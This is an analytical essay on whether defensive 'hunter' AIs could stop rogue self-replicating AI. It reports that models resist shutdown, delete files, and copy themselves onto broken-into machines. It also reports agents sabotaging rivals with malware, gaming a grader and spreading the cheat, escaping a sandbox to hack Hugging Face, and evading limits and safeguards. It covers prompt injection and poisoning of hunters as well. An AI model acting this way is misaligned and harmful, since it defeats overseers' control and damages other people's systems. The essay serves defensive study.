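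He treated the kill switch as optional, because stopping the rogue AI might matter more than recovering afterwards, and the AI might find the switch and use it against the vermin. But without a switch, people would have no way to stop the self-modifying worm they had released. The researchers at Xerox PARC had a working stop order for a much simpler program and still had to restart 100 machines by hand.

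The one real advantage of vermin is that they don't have to recognise their target. They occupy whatever computing power they find, so a disguise doesn't help the rogue AI. But they also take computing power from everyone else who uses those machines, so hospitals, banks and the defenders' own analysts would have slower computers in the middle of an emergency.

Vermin would also work much better against some rogue AIs than others. Losing powerful chips would hurt an AI that runs its own weights, but a light agent barely uses its server's computing power, so they might only slow it down. Vermeer noted that the plan also assumes the rogue AI hasn't found a way to lock vermin out of the machines it controls. Several ordinary worms closed the security hole they had used to get in, so a capable AI would probably do the same.

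### Hunter/killer AI

The second design, "hunter/killer AI", would spread to the systems that the rogue AI had reached and remove it from them. According to Vermeer, the defensive AI must be able to break into new systems and stay there, and be capable enough to contain or eradicate an adaptable opponent with substantial computing power of its own. It must also remain under human control, or at least be aligned with human interests.

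Vermeer doubted that anyone could meet the second and third requirements together. The rogue AI could act on its own judgement at any moment. A hunter that had to wait for approval, stay out of certain systems or avoid certain methods might be too slow or too predictable to catch it. If its builders lifted those limits, they would release a second AI with the independence and hacking skills that made the first one dangerous. Vermeer considered using a separate AI to enforce guardrails on the hunter, but these might also weaken the hunter.

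This conflict is hard to reconcile with his description of the tools as narrow models with restricted agency. A program that breaks into unfamiliar systems, stays hidden there and outwits an adaptable opponent is not narrow in any ordinary sense. LeCun's proposal has the same problem. Its specialist AI seems safe because it is narrow, but the job requires increasingly broad abilities.

Vermeer answered that the hunter might have far more computing power. A rogue AI would have to gather it from scattered devices and fight their defenses to keep it, while a government could give the hunter entire data centres. That advantage might make up for the limits that keep the hunter under control, provided that more computing power makes the hunter more capable.

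The advantage is plausible, but a hunter that spreads would lose much of it, because on a captured machine it would run on the same scavenged hardware as its target. To use a data centre, it would have to run mostly there and connect to infected machines remotely, without copying itself. This design would make the best use of the defenders' computing power. It would also be the easiest to control, because its operators could stop it by switching off their own computers.

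Extra computing power would help such a hunter to analyze captured copies, search them for weaknesses and watch many networks at once, but not to reach a machine that accepts no outside connections or is unplugged. Vermeer's scenario also includes a rogue AI that may have got into key systems and can survive without human maintainers. By then, the two sides might be fighting over the data centres too.

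### The alternatives to a hunter

Vermeer rated the AI tools as relatively more likely to work than his other two options, which is faint praise considering what those were.

A nuclear weapon exploded in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. The pulse peaks at 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. But a single explosion produces a field near that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimated that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A building with metal siding and no windows weakens the field tenfold, and the large computing facilities that would be the main targets may be well shielded. The attack could also wreck the power grid that people need to survive, and other nuclear powers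 might mistake it for a first strike.

Shutting down the internet would do less damage but would also be less likely to stop the AI. One way is to turn off the root servers that DNS lookups ultimately depend on. Twelve organizations run these servers, nine of them based in the United States and the rest in allied countries. But a rogue AI could store numerical addresses and connect without looking up names. The government could instead try to halt the routing of traffic between networks, but it would need control of nearly all the largest network providers, and most of those are probably outside the country. Physically cutting the connections would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, along with satellite links and private networks.

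A shutdown would also leave every copy of the rogue AI in place, and people would have to find and remove the copies without using the internet to coordinate. The hunter can remove copies but needs working connections to reach them. Vermeer suggested using the AI tools first and then shutting down parts of the internet to stop the rogue AI from spreading again, with the nuclear option as an absolute last resort. That order makes sense only if the hunter works quickly, because officials may have to cut the connections early to contain the outbreak, which could leave the hunter unable to reach the remaining copies.

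He concluded that none of the three options was likely to be reliable, and that AI tools remained highly speculative and carried their own risks. He recommended more research, international planning before any crisis, and above all prevention. He deliberately left out more limited measures, such as isolating a network or cutting power to a data centre, so his conclusion applies to an AI that has already spread worldwide. A defensive AI or a system administrator might do much better against a few hundred copies.

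### Byrnes on trust and timing

Steven Byrnes argued more broadly against relying on good AI to stop bad AI in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), saying that powerful good AGIs would fail to protect the world from out-of-control ones in many scenarios. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can.

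One reason is that an attacker may need to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect everything that matters. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* states this more formally in what it calls the single domain theorem. If an attacker can win in just one domain, and that domain is enough for a takeover, strong defenses elsewhere do not help. A hunter that excels at clearing networks would not stop a rogue AI that had already persuaded someone to release a pathogen.

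Timing makes the imbalance worse. If preventing a catastrophe takes more capability than causing one, an AI that can cause it may exist before any AI that can prevent it. Byrnes therefore counted the need to stop bad AGIs from being created as part of the problem. Hunters that can act only after a release start too late, much as Weaver said of good worms.

Byrnes also thought that people would not trust a good AGI enough to let it do the job. Even if it were safe, its operators might be unable to verify that, so they would have good reason to deny it access to power grids, military networks and other countries' computers, while a rogue AI would not need permission. Officials have hesitated over much smaller steps, such as uninstalling Coreflood.

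His third reason, a shortage of resources, seems to contradict Vermeer's hope that the hunter could have whole data centres, but both could be right at different times. A government that recognised the emergency could requisition enormous computing power. Before that, the data centres would be serving paying customers, and few people would want to fund a large defence against something that had not happened.

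Byrnes did not expect better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society to solve these problems. He saw only extreme alternatives, such as preventing anyone from building AGI, by force if necessary, or defending the world with friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, which would not let people correct them or shut them down. The second option gives up the control that Vermeer wanted to keep, for much the same reason that Vermeer feared keeping it might be impossible. It also makes any mistake in the defender's goals permanent.

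The remaining alternative was to build a massive defense system after an AGI had caused a catastrophe. Byrnes thought people were unlikely to carry out any of these measures, because safe and powerful AGI is hard to build, responsible people would be reluctant to use it aggressively, and a small error could be disastrous.

His argument is strongest against an AI that can do irreversible damage soon after it escapes. It is much weaker against the light agents in *Personality Self-Replicators*, which would mostly run scams, send spam and use up computing power, because defenders could make mistakes with those and try again. The essay says such agents might even serve as a rehearsal for the larger threats, because they would be the first replicators able to adapt individually as well as through evolution. It urges hosting companies, model providers and financial services to plan their response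 before the agents spread far, since removing them could become much harder once they begin to evolve.

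## What self-copying and fighting AI agents did in 2026

Vermeer had to guess what a rogue AI and its hunter would be able to do. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give a better idea of how well AI agents copy themselves and what they do when they interfere with each other.

### Copying on request

In the easiest test, the models did not have to break into the machine they copied themselves to. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, gave 32 models with public weights the login details for a second machine and told them to replicate themselves on it. Eleven did so at least once in ten attempts. Both machines were containers, or sealed-off compartments, on a single server with eight data-centre chips, and the copy had one chip to itself.

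An attempt counted as a success only if the copy was running and answered a greeting. The models had to find their own files, transfer them, install software the researchers had deliberately left off the requirements list, and start everything correctly. Two models, with 32 billion and 123 billion parameters, succeeded in seven attempts out of ten. A model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in three.

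Those results did not involve a threat of shutdown, which Pan and colleagues tested separately on one model, Qwen2.5-72B. In a single run, they told it to find its own program and prevent anyone from killing it, and it set up a background service that restarted the program when they killed it. In another test, they told the model to keep the system running during an upgrade, and it read a notice that the new version would permanently replace it. It then copied itself to another server. The paper describes this as copying without explicit instructions, but the order to keep the system running was close to an instruction to copy itself.

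When the second machine had too little disk space, the same model deleted files already there. A hunter facing such an agent would have to disable whatever restarts a copy before stopping the copy, and it could not restore the deleted files.

### Breaking in and then copying

In tests by Air and colleagues, each agent had to break into another machine by finding the weakness in a web application there, take full control of the machine and get a model running on it. The table shows how often this worked on the first target, excluding runs in which the model refused the task. The Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, have public weights.

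| Model doing the work | Where it ran | Took full control | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Two H100 chips | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 chip | 58% | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | One A100 chip | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | One A100 chip | 36% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Its provider's computers | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Its provider's computers | 97% | 81% |

The Claude models could not copy their own weights, which are private, so they installed the largest Qwen model instead. Their results show how well a strong hacking agent can plant another AI system on someone else's machine, rather than copy itself. GPT-5.4 also installed the Qwen model, in 33% of runs. Both families had improved quickly. Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and GPT-5, from August 2025, in none.

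Refusals lowered the practical success rate. The largest Qwen model refused 77 of its 124 runs, so it left a working copy in only 7% of all runs. But the refusals were inconsistent and depended on how the researchers described the task, so a defender could not count on them.

Breaking in was usually easier for the agents than copying themselves. Opus 4.5 took control of the target in all 37 of its runs but left a working copy in only six. The difficulty of copying helps defenders because that stage leaves the most obvious traces, such as a very large file transfer, sudden heavy use of the graphics chips and a new model server. But companies that work with AI produce the same traces every day. The agents also moved the files in several ways and configured each copy differently. Even the weights make a poor signature of the kind IBM's scanner used, because a public model's weights are the same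 on a hijacked server as on any computer where they were downloaded legitimately.

The copies could make further copies, but not reliably. Starting from a successful copy of the largest Qwen model, the second step worked 9% of the time and the third 6%. With one try at each step, about one in a thousand chains of three copies would succeed. A copy that survives its failures can keep trying, and at a 6% success rate it needs about 17 tries on average. Defenders could therefore shrink the population without catching every copy at once, if they found copies quickly enough that each left fewer than one successor on average.

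A longer demonstration used the 27-billion-parameter model on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave one instruction to an agent on the first machine. It broke into the second machine and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy to the fourth, through a different weakness each time. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, and the last one could have continued if the researchers had not stopped it. The first three machines ran on A100 chips, which rent for $1 to $2 an hour each.

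The targets were easy. None had a web firewall, intrusion detection or any other defensive layer, and each web application contained login details for the machine it ran on, which real applications rarely do. Each target also had chips powerful enough to run the model, which most servers on the internet lack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding machines that are powerful, reachable and vulnerable.

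### A worm that chooses its own way in

Guan and colleagues tested their adaptive worm on a network more like an ordinary company's, with 33 virtual machines that included Windows and Linux servers, workstations and small connected devices. The researchers planted at least one weakness in each machine, chosen from lists of flaws and mistakes that attackers exploit in practice. The worm used an unmodified public model from 2025 that fits on a single A100 chip.

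The researchers released it from one machine, left it alone for seven days, and repeated this 15 times. On average, it gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and started working copies on 20.4, or 62% of the network. In some runs it reached a seventh generation, meaning copies seven steps removed from the original.

The worm gained control of its target in 44% of single attempts. When it failed, the plan was usually sound but the code was faulty. Repeated attacks made up for these failures, because another copy would later try a machine that had resisted the first. The copies also shared the passwords they found and avoided attacking the same target at the same time. After a successful break-in, the worm copied itself 88% of the time, helped by tools the researchers had built for that step.

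Captured machines without a suitable chip sent their queries to the model through captured machines that had one. If one of those went offline, the others took over its work, so there was no central server for defenders to seize. The main runs did not fully test this arrangement because the researchers had too few chips and ran the model on a shared pool of them. In a separate test with chips attached, the worm set up its own model server and a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts.

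One patch could protect a computer from WannaCry, but not from a worm like this. The machines in Guan's network had different weaknesses, so a patch for one weakness would not have fixed the others. Many of the weaknesses were default passwords and bad settings rather than software flaws, and no company issues patches for those.

Fixing one weakness may not help much, even on the machine that had it. If a computer has five weaknesses and the worm has a 44% chance of getting in through each, its overall chance of getting in is about 94%. Fixing one weakness reduces that only to about 90%.

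New patches can also come too late. The researchers included three machines with vulnerabilities that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm could look up published information about them while it ran, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An organisation that spends a month testing a patch, as the US Navy did before Welchia, would be exposed throughout.

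Cleaning a machine is therefore much less permanent for a hunter than it was for Welchia, which could shut Blaster out by closing one hole. The simplest spreading equations, in which a cleaned machine stays clean, would be too optimistic. But a hunter with the same skills would also be harder to lock out, because if the worm closed the hole it had entered by, the hunter could look for another.

The hunter would also have more time. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, which is roughly four doublings from a single machine, or one every 30 hours. Blaster's early doubling time was nine minutes. The comparison is rough because the worm's growth was closer to a straight line than to a doubling curve. A response that started a day late would have been too late against Blaster but might still contain this worm. The worm is slow because each target requires hundreds of calls to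 the model, and Guan and colleagues expect faster models and chips to shorten the delay.

The worm several times rewrote part of its own program after a failed attempt. The researchers therefore kept all their containment outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not alter it. They also checked each machine independently, because they could not trust the worm's logs. A hunter would likewise be unable to trust reports from infected machines, and a stop command built into such a worm might not survive the next rewrite.

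### What the experts doubted

Jamieson O'Reilly, who runs the security company Dvuln, thought the tests by Air and colleagues were too easy. He told The Guardian that the environments they used were "like soft jelly in many cases", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He still considered the research valuable, but expected far less alarming results in a real company with even a medium level of monitoring. After Guan's worm appeared, he similarly distinguished laboratory success from real operations, according to Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm* (2026).

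Guan and colleagues accept much of O'Reilly's objection. Their network had no antivirus software or active firewalls, every machine was vulnerable, and every machine could reach all the others, which they call a worst case. They also limited the worm by giving it no means of hiding and leaving out improvements that would have made it harder to detect, so its traffic showed regular patterns that a monitoring system could have caught. The objection is a good reason not to expect a worm to take 62% of a well-run network. It applies less to the neglected machines that good worms were meant to reach, since nobody monitors those.

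Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research co-wrote the study by Air and colleagues. Futurism quotes him warning that the world is rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. That would require a model that sets out to escape, but in these experiments people told the agents to copy themselves. Air and colleagues cite a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication even as models' measured ability to do it rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

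Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals who use AI agents to automate known techniques. If they are right, the first AI worm that defenders have to remove will probably be following a person's instructions.

The same skills can also help defenders before any worm arrives. David Lie of the University of Toronto, who was not directly involved in the worm study, called the work a "wake-up call" but said AI can also help fix the weaknesses such a worm exploits (Mogensen, 2026, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*). A company can run an agent like Guan's on its own network to find and close holes, without needing a hunter to enter anyone else's network.

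### Three Claude agents and one server

None of these tests included an AI opponent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents fought each other without being asked to. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had seen similar behaviour when people used its models for real work. In the experiment, it told three agents running the same Claude model to rewrite the same program, which ran on a machine they shared. Each had to use a different programming language, so at most one could succeed. At first, none of them knew that the others existed.

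It ran the experiment 120 times for each model, and each run lasted four hours. Every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept finding and killing their rivals' programs, and planted malicious code that appeared to come from another agent. Anthropic says that the agents used increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware, but does not say how many runs went that far. One agent disguised its killing script as a harmless system monitor and called it a "reaper", the name Tomlinson had given his program half a century earlier.

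The contradictory instructions caused the conflict, and the agents' misreading of them made it worse. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out of the shared machine or when all but one gave up. In other runs, the agents worked out that their rivals had different orders. They removed their malicious code, agreed to a truce and asked a human to decide. "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," one of them wrote, referring to a hidden program it had been running.

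How runs ended depended heavily on the model. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Anthropic suspects that the more peaceful models are better at considering other agents' goals. General ability doesn't fully explain the difference, because agents running Mythos models often locked their rivals out first and reversed it later. A more capable agent that misjudges the situation can do more damage before it corrects itself. Anthropic did not test a remedy, such as a rule against touching other agents' files or a person on call.

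Willingness to compromise helps agents work together, but it could be a weakness in an agent that hunts rogue copies. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to test the three versions against each other and keep the fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. It won, and the others abandoned their users' instructions. If a rogue AI proposed a similar bargain, a hunter trained to settle disputes might accept it. A hunter that never compromised would behave more like the older models, which kept escalating against agents that had done nothing wrong.

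Anthropic also found that agents running the same model tend to make the same choices. When 30 of them started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their versions the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs, and they had no other way to coordinate. They sent it requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. Welchia overloaded networks because every copy scanned too fast, and a team of hunters built on one model could cause a similar overload even if nobody wrote a faulty scanner.

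Hunters would also have to rely on reports about machines they could not see. In one test, an agent made a series of decisions using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but it could have noticed that this source contradicted the others. Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85% even when the source lied often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. A rogue AI that had captured a few machines could send similar false reports.

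Agents did better when they could divide the work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security holes in 15 open-source projects. Those running Mythos Preview found 266, and some built tools and specialised. They were about as efficient as agents working separately on the same parts of the code, and the two groups found mostly different holes. Searching a large network for copies of a program is similar work, because an agent that misses one copy doesn't spoil another agent's search.

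### One hundred mathematics agents

The Claude agents had full control of the machine they fought over, but in an experiment at Google DeepMind, the agents that objected to their peers' behaviour had no power to stop it. The researchers set 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to work on 71 mathematical problems (Clark 2026, *Import AI 472*). The instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect it. Agents could post on a public board and message each other privately. Proofs accepted by the automatic grader went into a library that every agent could read.

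After 57 minutes, the agents had properly solved 37 problems. Then one found a way to make the grader accept a false proof. The false proof went into the library, where other agents could see how it worked, and within 27 minutes they had "solved" all 34 remaining problems, including some open questions in mathematics.

Most of the agents, 62%, never knew about the exploit. Only 9% cheated readily. Another 5% hesitated, then joined in when they saw that nobody was punishing the cheats and that honest work was losing to them. Each problem left the pool once an agent had submitted an accepted answer, so an agent could spend a long time on a real proof and lose the credit to a false one.

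The remaining 24% refused to cheat. They warned other agents, filed bug reports, suggested repairs to the grader and demanded that the organisers disqualify the cheats. One went on strike and recorded the decision in its research journal. They outnumbered the cheats 24 to 14 but changed nothing, because nobody read the reports as they came in. The agents also had no way to challenge a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever submitted it.

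This was a single run with one model, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. But it shows that detecting a problem is of little use unless someone can act on it in time. The researchers suggest giving agents shared channels that people can monitor, and ways to resolve disputes and apply gradually stronger penalties. That seems safer than letting each objecting agent delete its peers' work. The Claude agents had roughly that power and used it against other agents they had mistaken for saboteurs.

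Removing the first offender might not have been enough either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes experiments that placed one cheating agent in networks of 256 agents. In some networks each agent had six neighbours, so the researchers could trace how the cheating spread. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had. A hunter that assumed a single source could miss agents that had started cheating independently.

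### Agents on the open internet

In mid-June 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's began using an obscure German wiki as a message board. According to Clark, their research task allowed them to read the internet but not write to it, and they found a way around the restriction. They left about 18,000 posts, asking each other for answers and sharing ways to get past their limits. Their activity dropped sharply a day after OpenAI found out, probably because the company had stepped in.

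A more serious incident followed that summer. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, OpenAI was testing the security skills of some of its most advanced models when an agent escaped its isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the model library. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a swarm that formed from the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI was running. OpenAI investigated, and so did an outside team from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. They spent six days reconstructing how the swarm had formed, spread and broken into real systems. A defensive agent would have had to work out much of that while the swarm was still active.

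OpenAI was much better placed than a hunter to stop the agents, because it was running them and could cut off their access to its models. Hugging Face would still have had to check its own systems for anything the agents had changed or left behind.

Agents have also used other ordinary websites to coordinate. The UK's AI Security Institute found that agents running Mythos 5 communicated through public code repositories, even between separate test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* lists this among several recent cases. Such a channel would be hard to block because millions of programmers use the same sites, and a defender looking only for a botnet's command server would not find one.

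People have also directed agents at real targets. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. The group got around Claude's safeguards by having it split the work into harmless-looking pieces and pass them to other Claude agents. Guan and colleagues report that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the operation, and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each campaign. Michael Dalton, who works on security at OpenAI, expects attackers to start using groups of agents. "AI-orchestrated, fully-automated offensive attacks are real now," he said at a conference in August, according to Cyber Magazine (2026).

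Anthropic could close the accounts of a group that used Claude, but some attackers use models that no AI company is watching. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes decoy servers that looked like private AI models accidentally left open to the internet. Between March and May 2026, three separate operators used the decoys' models to run hacking or reverse-engineering tools. One had given its agent a personality meant to stop it refusing requests. The owner of an exposed server can stop this by requiring a password, but has to notice it first, and the operator can move to another exposed server.

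## Mistaken targets and loss of control over the hunter

An agent hunting a rogue AI would have to pick out a few copies among millions of machines, many of them running similar software for legitimate reasons.

### Signs of a rogue copy

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 experts about using open sources to detect loss of control and listed 12 kinds of trace that a rogue AI might leave. Ordinary automation leaves most of the same traces. The table combines several traces from their list with signs from the replication experiments.

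| Sign | Why a rogue copy might show it | Who else shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights on the disk | It runs its own model | Anyone who runs a public model |
| Steady calls to a model provider | It needs the provider's model for every step | Developers and companies that use agents |
| New servers and large file transfers | It is copying itself | Software deployment and backups |
| Many new accounts | It needs email, hosting and payment services | People who run many agents, and spammers |
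| Regular payments for computing | It rents servers or pays for model use | Almost any online business |
| Activity at all hours | It doesn't sleep | Scheduled jobs and monitoring programs |
| Closing the hole it came through | It keeps rivals out | Administrators, criminal worms and other hunters |

Weights are good evidence of a rogue copy only if they belong to a private model that nobody outside the company should have. Even then, a thief can convert them to another format so that the files no longer match the originals.

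One cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that monitoring traffic to model providers was the most reliable strategy available, because an agent that depends on a frontier model has to contact its provider. But so many developers now send such traffic that only an unusual amount or timing stands out. The method also misses copies that carry their own weights, which leave almost nothing for an outsider to see.

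Accounts and payments are also weak signs of a rogue copy. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. That is an average of nearly 90 agents per person, so opening accounts in bulk is normal there. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might spend about $75 a day on model use, which would not stand out on a company's bill. A rogue copy might also avoid paying by using stolen accounts or captured machines.

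The experts had more faith in an agent's output as evidence. A human attacker might disguise one function in a program, while an AI might disguise the whole program because the extra work takes it little effort. Such thoroughness may show that an AI did the work, but not that the work was unauthorised. Legitimate agents also overdo things. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user complaints about misbehaving agents, and 43% of them involve overeagerness.

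Bollinger and colleagues also suggest looking for an intruder that patches the hole it used, which they think human attackers don't directly parallel. Mirai's operators are a counterexample, since their worm closed the login services on the devices it captured. A careful hunter would also patch the hole, so two companies' hunters could mistake each other for rogue copies and fight, as the Claude agents did over a shared server.

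A security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that the industry had tried for years to flag abnormal behaviour automatically and "never really succeeded at that". Hand-written signatures for known threats had worked better, but an agent that builds new tools for each machine may leave no common signature. Negative selection relies on learning what is normal, which works badly when normal activity keeps changing. Another interviewee thought it was futile to try to tell agents from people by their technical traces, and would watch for harmful behaviour by either.

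A copy is rogue if nobody with authority over the machine wanted it there. The best evidence of that is often in the owner's or hosting company's records, or in the owner's answer to a simple question, and a hunter working from outside doesn't have either.

### The false-positive calculation

Suppose 1,000 of 10 million machines hold a rogue copy. A detector finds 99% of the copies and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other machines. It flags 990 machines that hold a rogue copy and about 10,000 that don't, so only 9% of the flagged machines hold one.

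In general, if a share *π* of machines is rogue, the detector finds a share *s* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the proportion of alarms that are right is

*P* = *sπ* / [*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)]

Because *π* is only one in 10,000 here, even a small *f* produces far more false alarms than real detections. For 99% of alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only ten machines, a false-positive rate of about one in a million. Hofmeyr and Forrest's network detector, despite its safeguards, raised four false alarms a day on 50 computers. At that rate, 10 million computers would produce 800,000 a day.

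As the hunt succeeds, a larger share of its alarms are false. When only ten copies are left, the original detector finds nearly all of them but still flags about 10,000 legitimate machines, so about one alarm in 1,000 is correct. The hunter can't stop there, because ten survivors can restore the population. It could skip machines it has already cleared, but it would then miss any rogue copy that moved to one of them.

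### Confirming first, deleting later

A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's. With the same error rates, it confirms 980 of the 990 rogue copies and wrongly confirms only about ten of the 10,000 legitimate machines, so 99% of the confirmed targets are rogue. But the two tests together miss 20 copies, and at the pace of the worm built by Guan and colleagues, those could become 1,000 again in about a week.

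It is hard to find two checks whose errors are independent. A company that runs a public model and starts new servers automatically could fail both a file check and a network check for innocent reasons. If the second check wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms for reasons like this, about 500 legitimate machines remain on the list and only two thirds of the confirmed targets are rogue. It is better to follow a technical check with a different kind of evidence, such as the owner's answer. A vote among several AI agents may add little. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment in which one persuasive hostile agent lowered a group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

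People could check every alarm, but at 15 minutes each, the original 11,000 alarms would take 100 analysts about 27 hours. Guan's worm would not quite double in that time. A replicator that made one new copy an hour, the slow end of the range in the tests by Air and colleagues, could double 27 times if it never ran out of machines.

Defenders can avoid some of this delay by isolating a suspicious machine before deciding whether to delete anything. The owner or hosting company cuts the machine's connections, pauses the suspicious program and saves its state. The copy can't spread during the check, and if the alarm was false, the owner gets the machine back with its data intact.

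Whether to isolate before checking depends on the harm on each side. Let *R* be the harm a rogue copy would do during the check, and *L* the harm of isolating a legitimate machine. Isolation is worthwhile if

*PR* > (1 − *P*)*L*

With *P* at 9%, *R* has to be about ten times *L*. That may well be true for an office computer whose users can do without it for an hour. Deleting the wrong program and its data does far more harm, so deletion needs much stronger evidence.

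Isolating a machine is not always reversible in practice, because reconnecting a hospital computer does not undo harm to a patient while it was offline. A hunter that entered over the internet also locks itself out if it cuts all the machine's connections. If it leaves one open for itself, the rogue copy may be able to use that connection too.

An agent that depends on a model provider is easier to suspend, because the provider can block its account, ask the customer about it, and restore access if the agent turns out to be legitimate. The customer still loses the service in the meantime.

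### When the target is right and the repair is wrong

Identifying the machine correctly doesn't make it safe to repair. In November 2026 a string of outages hit American companies and government agencies while many organisations were rushing to fix security holes that AI had found. An internal network for classified information went down at the National Security Agency (NSA), according to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after organisations patched PHP, a language that runs many websites, and that this had happened at the NSA.

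Hurried patching does not explain every outage that month. The government and several of the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that banks also blamed hurried repairs, while JPMorgan Chase publicly described its own problem as a software bug.

Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, months before the failure. A hunter that tested a repair for an hour would have had little chance of finding such a defect. The number of repairs adds to the risk. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Experts warned that rushed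 patches can fail because they change core systems.

These organisations were working on their own systems, with staff who understood them and could restore service. A hunter on a stranger's machine would have less information about it and might have to write a new fix for each weakness it found. Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is worse at patching flaws than at exploiting them. That is a reason for a hunter to remove the copy and leave the repair to the owner, despite the risk of reinfection, as the FBI did on the hacked Exchange servers.

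### Hijacking the hunter

To investigate a machine, a hunter has to read files and logs that its target may have written. The target can plant text there that the hunter's model mistakes for an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. If the attack works, the target gains control of the hunter, an agent with hacking skills and access to many other machines.

Public competitions run by the AI security company Gray Swan give some idea of how often a target might hijack a hunter. In a contest that ended in late November 2026, people tried to make 24 models break their rules. Their success rate ranged from 0.3% against the most resistant model to 11.4% against the least, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. A low failure rate per attempt is not enough for a hunter that meets many targets. If it visited 1,000 infected machines and each visit gave the target an independent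 0.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one hijacking would be about 95%. The contest did not test hunters, however, and a hunter's designers could add protections around the model.

Reid and colleagues recommend that agents treat anything they receive from outside tools as untrusted, and remove or quarantine text that looks like an instruction. A hunter should treat its target's files the same way, but it can't ignore every instruction it finds, because the instructions a rogue agent runs on are part of the evidence.

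A hunter trained on records of captured rogue agents can also be attacked through those records. A rogue AI that expected capture could leave misleading records for the hunter to learn from. Reid and colleagues cite research in which attackers altered a small fraction of an agent's training records, giving it a hidden weakness that survived later training. The resulting agents leaked confidential information more than 80% of the time.

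### Copying errors and borrowed shortcuts

A hunter that copies itself can also go wrong without an attacker. Suppose one copying operation in a million damages the code that makes a hunter stop. After 10 million copies, about ten hunters will fail to stop when ordered, and if they can still copy themselves, they will keep multiplying after the others have quit. The receiving machine can catch accidental damage to the original files by checking a digital signature before it runs the program, but this doesn't work for an agent's memory, which is supposed to change as the agent works.

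Bad habits can spread even if hunters never copy themselves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* describes experiments in which 94% of agents cheated after seeing that a checker had accepted a teammate's cheat. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On new problems, 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

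Hunters would need to share where the rogue copies are, but they don't all need to see how the others handled each case. Limiting the shared record to targets and confirmed evidence would make it harder for one hunter's shortcut to spread to the rest. It would also keep hunters from learning each other's good methods, unless people reviewed those first.

### Exceeding orders

Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It runs each model through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated. In early December 2026 the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

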